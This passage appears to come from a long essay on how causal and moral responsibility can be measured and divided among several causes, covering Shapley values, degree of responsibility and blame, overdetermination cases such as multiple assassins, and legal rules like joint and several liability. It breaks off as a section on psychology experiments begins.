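B has no share only if the modeller both takes the rain as given and treats A's conduct as all or nothing. When the rain was a player too, B had a share of 1/6, all of it from the order in which A joins first, B second and the rain last. Taking the rain as given rules that order out. Treating A's conduct as all or nothing rules out the case in which A releases only one of her units, where B's unit does make a difference.

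A share of 0 is correct as a measure of what B's release changed, because A's two units and the rain would have flooded the town anyway. But B acted on Wednesday, before anyone knew about the rain. If Thursday had stayed dry, the flood would have required both releases, and each agent's share would have been 1/2. B's share therefore depends on the weather the day after B acted, which makes it a poor basis for judging B's decision.

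For that purpose it seems better to average the shares over the weather that B had reason to expect. If rain has probability r, B's average share is (1 − r)/2 and A's is (1 + r)/2. Mu and Najib's method gave the two strategies the same shares.

Treating chance as a remainder gives A and B the same shares as treating it as background. It also shows how much of the outcome would have happened without them, which here is nothing, because one unit of rain can't flood the town. If a storm had brought three units instead, the town would have flooded without any releases, so A and B would get 0 and the remainder would be 1. If the storm were treated as a player, it would get only 2/3, and A and B would get 1/6 each, because their releases together would also have been enough to flood the town.

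The remainder thus reflects only the effect chance would have had alone, while the share chance gets as a player also reflects its effect in combination with people's actions. Giving the rain a share makes most sense when somebody will pay it, such as an insurer who covers weather damage, because otherwise it only reduces what the town can recover.

### A cold after the spraying

In most real cases, nobody can tell whether the outcome would have happened by chance anyway. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer in which Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield. Spraying raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20 per cent to 30 per cent, and a cold costs $300 in pain and lost work. Glenn, a neighbour, catches a cold, and the problem is to decide how much Joe should pay him.

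Before anyone falls ill, Glenn's expected loss is 0.2 × $300 = $60 without the spraying and 0.3 × $300 = $90 with it, so the spraying costs him $30. But the law doesn't allow him to sue until he has suffered some damage.

Chockler and Halpern explain the percentages by dividing people into three groups by immunity. Of every hundred neighbours who come into contact with a cold, 70 stay healthy whether or not Joe sprays, 20 catch it either way, and 10 catch it only if he sprays. Glenn fell ill, so he must belong to the second or third group, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 respectively.

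Spraying caused Glenn's cold only if he belongs to the third group, and its degree of responsibility is then 1. Joe's degree of blame, which is his expected degree of responsibility, is therefore 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, or $100. (The paper's sentence on which of the two remaining models makes spraying a cause has them reversed, but the result is correct.)

The two sums are consistent. If 30 out of every 100 neighbours fall ill and Joe pays $100 to each one who does, he pays an average of $30 per neighbour, which is what the spraying cost them.

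Glenn has to bear the remaining $200. This share differs from the rain's share of the flood because the spraying made either all the difference to Glenn's cold or none. The 1/3 is the probability that it made all the difference.

Courts don't always divide damages in this way. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule that links a disease to a source only if that source more than doubled the risk. Joe's spraying multiplied the risk by 1.5, so under this rule he would pay nothing.

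In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered a case of mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure to asbestos at work and in the general environment. The exposure at work had multiplied the risk by only about 1.18, but the court assigned it full responsibility because it had materially increased the risk. The calculation used for Joe would assign the exposure at work a share of 0.18/1.18, or about 15 per cent. Joe might owe the full $300 under the court's approach.

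### Two risk factors and a background

Luo and colleagues extend the calculation to two risk factors. Their example is a worker who smoked, handled asbestos and developed lung cancer. They take the following risks of lung cancer from a Norwegian study.

| Exposure | Risk of lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12% |
| Smoking only | 0.95% |
| Asbestos only | 0.67% |
| Both | 4.51% |

A person's *causal type* lists what would happen to that person under each of the four combinations of exposures. If neither exposure ever protects anyone, a worker who had both and got cancer must belong to one of five types. Luo and colleagues assign shares within each type, giving nothing to a factor that makes no difference and half each to two factors that both matter.

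| The worker gets cancer | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Background's share | Probability of the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 50% | 50% | 0% | 66.74–78.94% |
| Whenever he smokes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.21–18.40% |
| Whenever he is exposed to asbestos | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0–12.20% |
| With either exposure | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0–12.20% |
| In any case | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.66% |

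The overall shares are averages over these types, weighted by the probability of each type given that the worker had both exposures and got cancer. Smoking gets 51.77 per cent, asbestos gets 45.57 per cent and the background gets 2.66 per cent.

Nobody can observe a worker's type, because he lived through only one of the four combinations of exposures. The four risks don't determine the probabilities of the types, so most of those probabilities appear as ranges. The average shares are still exact. With the four risks fixed, raising the probability of the type that gets cancer with either exposure raises the probability of the type that needs both by the same amount, and lowers the probability of each single-factor type by that amount. Smoking's average share doesn't change, because its share is one half in each of the two types that become more likely and the whole in the smoking-only type,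 which becomes less likely.

One can also obtain these averages without mentioning types. Write $r_0$ for the risk with neither exposure, $r_S$ and $r_A$ for the risks with smoking or asbestos alone, and $r_{SA}$ for the risk with both. Smoking's share is

$$\frac{(r_S-r_0)+(r_{SA}-r_A)}{2\,r_{SA}}$$

Smoking raises the risk by 0.83 points if added first and by 3.84 points if added after asbestos. The average, 2.335 points, is 51.77 per cent of 4.51. This average is the Shapley value for smoking, with the two exposures as players and chance as the remainder. With a single exposure, the same method divides the rise in risk by the final risk, which for Joe gives 10/30 = 1/3.

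The result depends on several assumptions. One is that there is no confounding, which means that people with different combinations of exposures don't differ in other ways that affect their risk of cancer, at least after adjusting for what the researchers measured. Another, called monotonicity, is that neither exposure protects anyone from cancer. The result also assumes that neither exposure affects the other, which excludes cases where a later act depends on an earlier one.

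The shares must also satisfy a balance condition, which requires each factor's shares in the two types where the exposures interact to add up to the same total as its shares in the two single-factor types. Dividing responsibility equally between active factors satisfies this condition, since smoking's shares are 50 + 50 in the first pair of types and 100 + 0 in the second.

Other rules satisfy it too. Luo and colleagues describe one that gives the background some of the responsibility in every type, including 40 per cent when the cancer needed both exposures. Under this rule, the overall shares are 37.38 per cent for the background, 32.55 per cent for smoking and 30.07 per cent for asbestos.

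Another rule, which penalises exposure at work more heavily, violates the balance condition, so the data give only a range for each share. Smoking's share is between 40.20 and 41.42 per cent, and that of asbestos is between 56.19 and 57.41 per cent. Not knowing the workers' types leaves an uncertainty of little more than one percentage point here, while the choice of rule can change the background's share by almost 35 percentage points. Luo and colleagues leave the question of how to choose a rule to others.

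A background share of 2.66 per cent may seem low, because more than 95 per cent of people with both exposures did not get lung cancer, so chance or unknown susceptibility strongly influenced who fell ill. The first rule doesn't count this influence because it gives the background a share only where the worker would have got cancer without either exposure. A larger share could reflect susceptibility's role in the other cases, but the four risks aren't enough to determine how much larger it should be.

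In the reservoir example, the weather corresponds to the causal type. If it rains, A's releases alone are enough to cause the flood, and if it doesn't, both agents' releases are necessary. Unlike with the causal type, everyone knows by Friday whether it rained.

### Models that agree on every probability

The assumption that nobody is protected matters a great deal. Suppose insecticide gives some neighbours colds and protects others, perhaps by killing insects that would have weakened them. Each row below describes a hundred neighbours, of whom 30 catch a cold if Joe sprays and 20 if he doesn't.

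| Model | Cold either way | Only if he sprays | Only if he doesn't | Never | Joe's blame for a cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying protects nobody | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 10/30 = 1/3 |
| The two outcomes are independent | 6 | 24 | 14 | 56 | 24/30 = 4/5 |
| Nobody falls ill either way | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30/30 = 1 |

Depending on the model, Joe would owe Glenn $100, $240 or $300. Researchers couldn't tell these models apart even with a perfect experiment on millions of people, because each person either lives near a sprayed field or doesn't, and no one can observe what would have happened to the same person in the other case. The probabilities determine how many more colds occur with spraying, but not which colds the spraying caused.

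There is still a good practical case for charging Joe $100 per cold. In all three models, spraying leads to ten more colds per hundred neighbours and costs them an average of $30 each. That charge makes Joe bear exactly that cost. If he paid for every cold the spraying caused, he would pay an average of $72 per neighbour in the second model, because he would get no credit for the colds he prevented. This argument supports $100 as a rule for compensation, but it doesn't show that the probability that spraying caused Glenn's cold is 1/3.

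Triantafyllou and colleagues face the same problem with decisions made over many steps. Their framework starts with the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and what the agents do. These probabilities are enough to simulate a new game, but not to determine how a past game would have gone if somebody had acted differently.

In the structural causal model used by Triantafyllou and colleagues, each new state is a deterministic function of the previous state, the agents' acts and some hidden noise. Many such functions produce the same probabilities but give different answers about how a game would have gone if an agent had acted differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the choice of model can therefore significantly affect claims about causes.

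Their experiments use *Gumbel-Max* models, from work by Oberst and Sontag. For each possible next state, a Gumbel-Max model takes the logarithm of the state's probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. The state with the highest total occurs. To find what would have happened after a different act, one keeps random numbers that fit the actual result and substitutes the new act's probabilities.

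These models have a property called *counterfactual stability*. If a different act would have doubled the probability of the state that actually occurred, without increasing any other state's probability by as large a factor, the same state would still have occurred. A less restricted model could imply that another state would have occurred instead, even though the act favoured the actual one.

When there are only two possible outcomes, counterfactual stability has the same effect as monotonicity. Anyone who catches a cold without spraying would also catch one with it, so under a Gumbel-Max model, Joe belongs in the first row of the table and gets 1/3. The assumption is sensible, but it is a convention. Averaging over many contexts that fit what happened, as Triantafyllou and Radanovic did in their card games, still leaves the result dependent on the chosen model, since every context belongs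 to that model.

### A poison that usually fails

Chance can also come between an act and its result. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) compares two people who each start a fire by dropping a lit match. The first drops it beside a fuel pump. The second drops it two hundred feet away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which then runs to the petrol station. Urbaniak and colleagues think the second person is less responsible.

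Urbaniak and colleagues' measure, *probabilistic causal impact*, combines two tests. An act passes both if the outcome would not have occurred without it and would still have occurred with it. Halpern's 2015 definition requires only one selection of variables that, when held at their actual values, makes the outcome depend on the act. Probabilistic causal impact averages over all the selections instead, so an act scores higher if it passes under more of them.

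One test of the measure is a well-known puzzle about a traveller in the desert. One enemy puts cyanide in his canteen, and another shoots the canteen and empties it. If the traveller drinks before the canteen is shot, the cyanide kills him. Otherwise he dies of thirst. An autopsy shows which happened, and Pearl's *probability of actual causation* is then 1 for the enemy whose method killed him and 0 for the other.

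Suppose it was cyanide. The intermediate variables are whether the poison took effect and whether thirst did. Urbaniak and colleagues give a weight of 1/3 to holding neither variable fixed, 1/6 to holding each one alone, and 1/3 to holding both. They also let the other enemy's act vary, so without the poison there is a 1/2 chance that the traveller dies of thirst.

- If one removes the poison and holds nothing fixed, the traveller survives half the time.
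- If one holds fixed that thirst did not kill him, he always survives.
- If one holds fixed that the poison took effect, he always dies.

The poisoner therefore scores 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1 = 1/3, and the shooter scores 5/24. If the traveller died of thirst, the scores are reversed.

In the second version of the story, the dose is so weak that it kills only one time in ten, and the model has an extra variable for whether the cyanide was fatal.

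| Dose | What killed the traveller | Poisoner | Shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Cyanide | 1/3 | 5/24 |
| Reliable | Thirst | 5/24 | 1/3 |
| Weak | Cyanide | 5/24 | 7/48 |
| Weak | Thirst | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Urbaniak and colleagues wanted the poisoner's score to fall when his method became unreliable, and it does, from 1/3 to 5/24. They also wanted the enemy whose method killed the traveller to score higher than the other enemy, and a successful shooter to score higher than a successful poisoner who used a weak dose. The scores in the table meet all three requirements. Pearl's measure meets only the second, because it gives every successful killer a score of 1, however unreliable his method was.

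However, the one-in-ten chance does not affect the poisoner's lower score. Once the autopsy shows that cyanide killed the traveller, the calculation takes it as fixed that this dose was fatal. The score would also be 5/24 if the dose killed nine times in ten. It would be the same for a dose that always killed, provided the model still had separate variables for swallowing the poison and dying from it.

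The score falls because the extra variable changes the weights, which is also how Urbaniak and colleagues explain it. Holding nothing fixed now has a weight of 1/4, and the only selection under which the poisoner always passes has a weight of 1/12, so his score is 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/12 × 1 = 5/24. Something similar happened at the reservoir when a break in the rain split one event into two and changed everyone else's shares.

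The shooter's higher score after a death from thirst, 1/2 instead of 1/3, has something to do with the weakness of the poison. But the calculation assumes that the dose would have failed, which an autopsy couldn't show if the traveller never drank it. If we instead assume only that the dose had probability α of being fatal, the shooter's score is 1/2 − α/8, or 0.4875 when α = 0.1. The poison's reliability then affects the shooter's score, even though he didn't use the poison.

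The lower scores in the table should also be read with caution. Urbaniak and colleagues say that both tests use the same assumption about whether the other enemy acted. On that basis, if the traveller dies of thirst and the weak dose would have failed, the poisoner should score 0, because without the poison the traveller survives only if the shooter did nothing, and in that case adding the poison doesn't kill him. The published figure of 1/8 results if each test draws the shooter's act separately.

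It is also debatable whether an unreliable method should lower the score once it has worked. A weak dose that killed the traveller had the same effect as a strong one would have had. The poisoner's uncertainty seems more relevant to blame, and the existing measures of blame already account for it.

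## Overdetermination: whether extra causes should reduce anyone's responsibility

In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein describes two versions of a case in which two assassins, unaware of each other, each fire one bullet at the same man, and he dies. In the first version, either bullet would have killed him. In the second, he is unusually hardy, though neither assassin knows it, and it takes both bullets to kill him. The assassins do the same thing with the same intention in both versions, so the puzzle is whether each is as responsible for the death in one version as in the other.

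The measures already described disagree about this. The table adds pure difference-making, which scores an act 1 if it passes the but-for test and 0 if it fails. The last two columns extend the two versions to n assassins.

| Measure | Either bullet is enough | It takes both | Any one of n is enough | It takes all n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure difference-making | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 1/n | 1 |
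| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/n | 1/n |

Suppose two assassins each shoot a man, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If only one had held his fire, the man would still have died, so a pure difference-making measure gives each assassin a responsibility score of 0. This conflicts with the intuition that someone killed him.

The degree of responsibility stays above zero in these cases, but it shrinks as more people each do enough to cause the outcome. Bernstein imagines a hundred assassins who each press a button, when any one button would launch a fatal missile strike. Each assassin scores 1/100. She reports that many people think the number of assassins lessens the responsibility of each. Still, it is hard to believe that a man who would have scored 1 by himself should score a hundredth of that because ninety-nine strangers also pressed their buttons. If the strike requires all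 hundred buttons, each assassin scores 1, which conflicts with a different intuition, that people who can only kill together each do part of the killing.

The Shapley value gives the same figures in both versions, so it conflicts with the view that responsibility is greater in either version than in the other. It also lowers an assassin's share by the same amount whether the others were partners he needed or strangers he didn't need.

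### Producing a death and making a difference to it

Bernstein considers three answers to her puzzle: when either bullet was enough, the assassins may be equally responsible, more responsible, or less responsible than in the other version. She rejects the first because of a principle she calls Proportionality, which holds that people's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution to it. If the assassins' causal contributions differ between the versions, their responsibility must differ too.

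Which version makes the assassins more responsible depends on what one takes causation to be. One idea, the *productive* one, is that a cause produces its effect by passing something on to it, such as energy. On this idea the assassins are more responsible in the first version, where either bullet was enough, because each delivered everything it takes to kill a man, whereas each delivered only part of it when both bullets were needed.

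The other idea is that an effect depends on its cause. Bernstein supports it with the case of five soldiers ordered to launch a weapon at innocent children, which requires all five to press their buttons. Four press theirs, the fifth refuses, and the children live. One refusal achieved as much as five would have, which suggests that each button matters as much as a button that could launch the weapon alone. On this *dependent* idea, the assassins are more responsible when both bullets were needed. The degree of responsibility and pure difference-making also give this answer, while nothing in the table gives the productive idea's answer.

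Bernstein concludes that "causal contribution" is indeterminate between the two ideas, and that no clear rule decides which to use in moral judgement. She also concludes that none of the leading theories of causation captures the differences that matter morally. If a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test and a politician then presses the button, the scientist has transferred far more energy, yet the politician seems more responsible for the launch. A simple counterfactual theory does not allow for degrees of causation. Models with variables and interventions, such as Chockler and Halpern's, can do better, but she thinks that much of their success comes from judgements about norms and expectations that the modeller has built into them.

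That criticism has some force in cases like the poisoned coffee, where no rule got the right answer from the equations alone. It has less force here, because a model with two shots and a death yields 1/2 and 1 without any view about what is normal. We still have to judge whether those numbers have anything to do with how much to blame the assassins.

### The dilution argument

The complaint about the hundred assassins amounts to an argument:

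1. A stranger's redundant act does not change what the agent did.
2. How responsible the agent is for an outcome depends only on what she did.
3. Therefore, a stranger's redundant act cannot make her less responsible for it.

Both premises contain the phrase "what she did", which can mean two things. Suppose it means only that she took aim and fired. The first premise is then clearly true, but the second makes her responsibility independent of everything that happened after the bullet left the gun, including whether it hit anybody. An assassin who missed would be as responsible for the death as one who killed the man. Anyone who accepts this doesn't need a measure of causal contribution.

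Suppose instead that "what she did" includes what she brought about. The second premise is now reasonable, but whether the first is true depends on how we understand causation. It is true if causes produce their effects, because her bullet does the same damage whether or not another arrives with it. But if an effect must depend on its cause, the premise is false, because the stranger's shot means that hers no longer decides whether the man lives. A defender of the degree of responsibility can therefore reject the first premise, and the argument will persuade only people who already think of causes as producing their effects.

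A more common reply is that these measures track causal share, not fault. Chockler and Halpern's alternative name for their measure, "degree of criticality", fits this reading. How critical an act is depends on other acts, just as whether someone is the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there. If the number measures only criticality, the second premise is false of it, and it is not strange that the number falls when a stranger opens fire.

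This reply works well for Bernstein's assassins. Each thinks he is alone and that one bullet will be enough, so given his beliefs, his shot is certain to be critical. His degree of blame, or expected responsibility, is therefore 1 in both versions, even though the stranger's bullet lowers his causal score.

Degree of blame is supposed to measure fault, but it too is diluted when the assassins know about each other. If each of a hundred is certain that the other ninety-nine will press their buttons, his degree of blame is only 1/100. Proportionality, the principle that moral responsibility is in proportion to causal contribution, leads to dilution even without such knowledge. If the degree of responsibility measures causal contribution, then adding a second gunman halves the first one's moral responsibility whether or not either knows about the other. One has to give up either Proportionality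 or the use of degree of responsibility to measure causal contribution.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

The claim that the measures track causal share assumes that causation, or something close to it, comes in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) lists several philosophers who have claimed that it does. Legal writers have often denied it. *Cause and Context* (Kaiserman, 2016) quotes Pearson and Wright, who hold that a condition either was a cause or was not, and Barker and Steele, who call the idea of relative contributions to an indivisible injury "seemingly oxymoronic".

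The word "indivisible" is important there because a death, unlike a financial loss, can't be divided into parts with different causes. If one company breaks a contract worth £100 and another breaks one worth £400, the second has clearly caused a larger part of the £500 loss.

Braham and van Hees proposed a measure in 2009 that tries to give degrees a clear meaning even so. They start from the idea, described earlier, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of events sufficient for the outcome. As Kaiserman presents the measure, one lists the sets that were just sufficient, so that removing any member would leave the set too weak, and counts how many of them each event belongs to. If event i belongs to s<sub>i</sub> of these sets, its degree of causal contribution is

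$$\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

where the sum covers all the causes. When either bullet was enough, there are two such sets with one bullet in each, and when it took both, there is one set with two bullets in it. Each assassin gets 1/2 either way. At the reservoir, any three of the four units are just sufficient for the flood. That makes four sets, each event belongs to three of them, and each gets 3/12 = 1/4. For identical causes the measure always gives 1/n, like the Shapley value, so it dilutes responsibility in the same way.

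In another of Bernstein's examples, the causes are unequal. Joe needs $800 for rent. Two friends owe him $300 each, two others owe him $500 each, nobody pays, and he loses his home. Any two repayments would have covered the rent except the two of $300. Bernstein thinks the friends who owed $500 are intuitively more responsible.

The two failures to repay $500 were together just sufficient for Joe to lose his home, because the other two debts came to only $600. Either of those failures was also just sufficient when combined with both failures to repay $300. Each friend belongs to two of these three sets, so each gets a 1/4 share of responsibility, regardless of how much they owed. But one can also count larger sufficient sets, provided they would no longer be sufficient without the friend's failure. Each friend who owed $500 is then necessary in four sets and each of the others in two, which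 gives shares of 1/3 and 1/6.

Kaiserman reports that Braham and van Hees's measure matches different indices of voting power on different readings. The second reading gives the Banzhaf index, rescaled so that the shares sum to 1, which in this case agrees with both Bernstein's intuition and the Shapley value. The unweighted degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all four friends, since each becomes critical if one friend with a $500 debt pays it.

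Kaiserman's own objection is that the measure is uninformative unless there were more causes than necessary. If a crash required both a drunk driver and a rainstorm, there is only one sufficient set of causes, and the measure assigns half to each, however large a part the drinking played.

### Contributing to a causing

Kaiserman thinks that both sides of the debate about whether causation comes in degrees are partly right. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounds it a lot, but if her arms are longer than Bob's, she contributes more to surrounding it. In the same way, he says, causing an effect is all or nothing, but the events that together cause it can contribute to different extents.

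He also allows one effect to have several causings, just as two separate fences can surround one tree. If either bullet alone was enough to kill the man, his death had two causings, each consisting of one shot. If both were needed, it had one causing, to which both shots contributed.

For events that together cause an effect E, Kaiserman compares how close each came to guaranteeing E by itself. The contribution of event C<sub>i</sub> to that causing is

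$$\frac{P(E\mid C_i)}{\sum_j P(E\mid C_j)}$$

where the sum covers only the events in that causing, and the probabilities depend on which background facts one holds fixed. An assassin whose bullet was enough gets 1, because he is the only member of his causing. If it took both bullets and the two men were equally likely to shoot, each gets 1/2. With n assassins the figures are 1 and 1/n. This is the productive answer that was missing from the first table, and it reverses the ranking given by the degree of responsibility.

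| Measure | Each of n identical causes when it takes q | Each event at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Pure difference-making | 1 if n = q, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/(n − q + 1) | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, and Braham and van Hees | 1/n | 1/4 |
| Kaiserman, if all are equally likely | 1/q | 1/3 |

Redundant causes lower both the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value. Kaiserman's measure falls only if the outcome requires more causes, so it satisfies the conclusion of the dilution argument for identical causes. In the reservoir example, a fifth unit of water would leave each event's contribution at 1/3.

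His main example is a committee in which the chair has two votes and three other members have one each. All four vote against replacing some outdated equipment, which later injures an employee. Three votes were enough, so the chair and any one other member were just sufficient, and so were the three ordinary members together. If everyone was as likely as not to vote that way, the injury had probability 0.875 given the chair's vote and 0.625 given any other member's. The chair therefore contributed about 0.58 to each causing she took part in. An ordinary member contributed about 0.42 to the causing with the chair and 1/3 to the one without her. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all four votes. (Kaiserman adds two more ordinary members and reports contributions of about 0.34 for the chair and 0.33 for each of two colleagues. He seems to have counted some combinations of votes twice, and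 the figures should be about 0.39 and 0.30.)

Relying on probability gives a strange result in the case where both bullets were needed to kill the victim. Suppose that the first assassin was 90 per cent likely to shoot and the second only 10 per cent likely. Given the first man's shot, the probability of death is the probability that the second man shoots too, which is 0.1. Given the second man's shot, it is 0.9. So the first assassin contributed 0.1 and the second 0.9, although their bullets did equal damage. The first man's score is lower because his accomplice was less likely to shoot. Kaiserman refines the formula by supposing that an intervention makes each event happen. This removes misleading correlations between the causes but does not change these figures.

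This casts doubt on whether the formula measures what people mean when they say that one cause contributed more than another. Alice's and Bob's contributions can be measured by comparing how far each person's arms reach around the tree. For a bullet in a hardy victim, the only obvious counterpart to arm length is the damage it did, which the formula does not include.

### Responsible for fewer things, but no less to blame

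The dilution argument seems right about blame, and the pure difference-making view seems right that neither assassin decided whether the man would live. Swenson (2019), in *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, tries to accommodate both claims by separating the *degree* of a person's responsibility, which is how much blame she deserves, from its *scope*, which is the set of things she deserves it for.

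Swenson holds that luck changes what people are responsible for but not how much blame they deserve. He uses the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's example of two would-be murderers. George shoots Henry and kills him. Georg shoots at Henrik in exactly the same way, but a large bird gets in front of the bullet. On Swenson's view, the two deserve equal blame, but George is to blame for one more thing, Henry's death. If each deserves ten units of blame, we may assign George's ten to the killing or divide them between the killing and the attempt, but the total is still ten.

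Swenson combines this with the strict requirement that a person is responsible for something only if she could have acted so that it would not, or at least might not, have happened. Suppose that Alissa and Emily both break a window by throwing rocks, and Alissa could not have stopped Emily. Alissa is then not responsible for the window's destruction, but she deserves exactly as much blame as if she had been alone.

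On this view, Bernstein's assassins all have the same degree of blame in both versions of the case. Each is also responsible for the death if both bullets were needed, but not if either was enough. Pure difference-making assigns them zero responsibility in the second version, which is therefore acceptable as a claim about scope, meaning what they are responsible for. It is outrageous only if it is taken to mean that they are blameless.

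It is still hard to accept that when a man dies of two deliberate gunshots, nobody is responsible for his death. Swenson answers that Alissa could have avoided *causing* the destruction of the window, even though it would have broken anyway, so she is plausibly responsible for causing it. Likewise, each assassin is responsible for causing the death. This distinction may be too fine to remove the difficulty. Swenson supports it partly by suggesting that people who hold Alissa responsible for the broken window are confusing degree with scope, but his evidence for this psychological claim is largely his own reaction once he has the distinction in mind. Carolina Sartorio ultimately rejects his treatment of cases like that of Jones and Black, but he quotes her as granting that it captures why Black's presence doesn't seem to make Jones less blameworthy.

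Scope still matters on this view because it affects who should pay. If Neal and Chris each recklessly fire a rocket into the air and only Neal's burns down your house, they deserve equal blame, but Swenson thinks it is more fitting for Neal to compensate you. In overdetermined cases, compensation depends on responsibility for causing the harm, so Alissa owes the full price of the window despite Emily's rock.

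### The share of a rescue

The same problem arises when people do good together. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against the "share of the total" view, on which each person who helps to produce a benefit counts as having produced an equal share of it. In one counterexample, a hundred people will die unless four rescuers act together, and only four are available. One of the four could instead save fifty other people on her own. Her share of the joint rescue would be only 25 lives (100/4). If she decides by comparing shares, she will save the fifty and the hundred will die.

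The share view can also give a person too much credit. Philosophy Now retells a case in which a fifth person considers joining a rescue of 100 people that doesn't need her. By the share view, she would be responsible for saving 100/5 = 20 lives. But she would add nothing to the rescue, so she should go where she can save someone.

These shares are also Shapley values, which credit each rescuer with 25 lives when there are four rescuers and 20 when there are five. Pure difference-making credits each with 100 lives in the first case and 0 in the second, the numbers a rescuer needs when deciding what to do. The degree of responsibility is 1 with four rescuers and 1/2 with five, so with five rescuers it also credits someone who made no difference.

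Individual effects don't have to add up to the total, so four rescuers may each have saved a hundred lives even if only a hundred people were in danger. The essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate that a speaker wins by two judges to one. The result depended on the speaker and on both judges in the majority, so each of the three made the whole difference to it.

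Parfit's cases are a good reason not to choose between actions by comparing shares, but shares may still be useful afterwards, for example if the rescuers have to divide a reward. Pure difference-making guides the rescuers correctly, but it is a very poor measure of blame in cases like the firing squad with ten loaded rifles. It seems that one number cannot be used both to decide what to do and to judge what somebody has done.

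### Owing the whole and bearing a part

Courts can hold several people fully liable for one harm without collecting payment for it more than once. Kaiserman illustrates this with two companies that negligently keep outdated equipment. Each company's equipment short-circuits and starts a fire. In one version, the fires are small and would have died out separately, but they join and burn down Greta's house. In another, each fire is large enough to burn down the house on its own, and they reach it together. These cases match Bernstein's two, with a house in place of the victim.

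Under *joint and several liability*, Greta may sue either company for her entire loss in either version. If the loss is $100,000 and a fair division would be 40 per cent for Big Corp and 60 per cent for Little Corp, Greta can demand the full $100,000 from Big Corp, which can then claim $60,000 from Little Corp. Under the older common law, a company that paid everything could recover nothing from the other. Most jurisdictions have since created a right of contribution by statute, and England's current rule is in an Act of 1978.

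The arrangement protects Greta if one company cannot pay. If Little Corp is bankrupt, Big Corp must pay the whole $100,000. Under *proportionate liability*, which New South Wales adopted for some claims in 2002, each company owes only its own share. Greta would then get $40,000 and bear the other $60,000 of the loss herself.

In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) defends a proportionate rule, under which a defendant owes compensation only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. If the fires had to join to cause the loss, Big Corp owes only 40 per cent. Kaiserman grants that this may be unjust to Greta if Little Corp is bankrupt, but he thinks that relieving misfortune is the state's job and that private lawsuits exist only to correct wrongs between particular people.

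If either fire was enough to cause the whole loss, each company caused all of it, so Kaiserman thinks each owes all of it. Once one company pays, nothing is left to repair, and he thinks that company has no claim against the other because the other never wronged it. Big Corp could therefore bear the entire cost while Little Corp pays nothing. He admits this seems unfair but says the unfairness is a matter for criminal punishment.

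That seems too quick. If two people sign for a loan and one repays all of it, she can reasonably ask the other for half, although the other has done her no wrong, because she has paid a debt they both owed. The same reasoning supports a claim by Big Corp, whether or not the fires had to join.

Under Kaiserman's rule, a conspirator can also reduce his liability by recruiting an accomplice whose help is necessary. In Kaiserman's example, Qadir wants to kill Robert and persuades Susie to help. Each inflicts a non-fatal injury, and the two injuries together kill Robert, so each owes only part of the damages. A redundant accomplice would not reduce Qadir's liability, because his own act would still cause the death by itself. The degree of responsibility gives the opposite results, since a redundant accomplice lowers Qadir's score and a necessary one does not. Kaiserman suggests treating conspirators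 as a single group agent that is liable for all the damages, with each member's liability depending partly on their position in the group.

At the reservoir, the releases on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday were just sufficient for the flood without the rain. If the three were equally likely, each contributed 1/3 to that causing. (When an act belongs to several causings, Kaiserman uses its largest contribution. An average, he points out, would reward a successful poisoner for also taking part in a shooting that needed two gunmen.) If we add A's two contributions, she owes two-thirds of the damage and B owes one-third, so the town can recover its whole loss from them. The rain overdetermined the flood but does not reduce what either agent owes. By contrast, when A, B and the rain were the players, their Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 left a sixth of the damage to the weather.

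Joint and several liability does show that each company can be fully liable even though they share the cost. Each owes Greta the full amount, but one payment settles both debts to her, and how the companies split the bill is a matter between them. For the same reason, scores that add up to more than 1 need not be a mistake if they are used only to decide whom the victim may sue.

But the legal rule is weak evidence that each wrongdoer is fully *responsible*. It treats both versions of the fire alike, so it doesn't help decide whether extra causes matter. Much of its appeal is that the wrongdoers, rather than the victim, bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt.

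The compatibility also depends on the kind of burden. Greta's loss has a fixed size, so whatever one company pays reduces what she can still claim from the other. Punishment and blame have no fixed total to divide, so one of Bernstein's assassins serving twenty years for the murder is no reason to take twenty years off the other's sentence. An extra wrongdoer can therefore reduce what each must finally pay towards the damage without reducing how much blame each deserves.

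## How people divide responsibility in experiments

Arguments for and against these measures often appeal to intuition. Bernstein reports that many people think each of a hundred assassins is less responsible because of the other ninety-nine, and Chockler and Halpern expect readers to agree that a vote matters more in a 6–5 election than in an 11–0 one. Psychologists have tested such claims, mostly with team games in which the rules fix how the players' results combine and nobody intends harm.

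### Counting triangles

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) ran the first experimental test of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. The 69 participants each played ten rounds of a game on a team with three computer players. In each round, the players had to count the triangles in a complicated figure, which the participant saw for 12 seconds, and the four players' errors determined whether the team won. The participant then rated every player's responsibility for the result, including their own, from 0 to 10.

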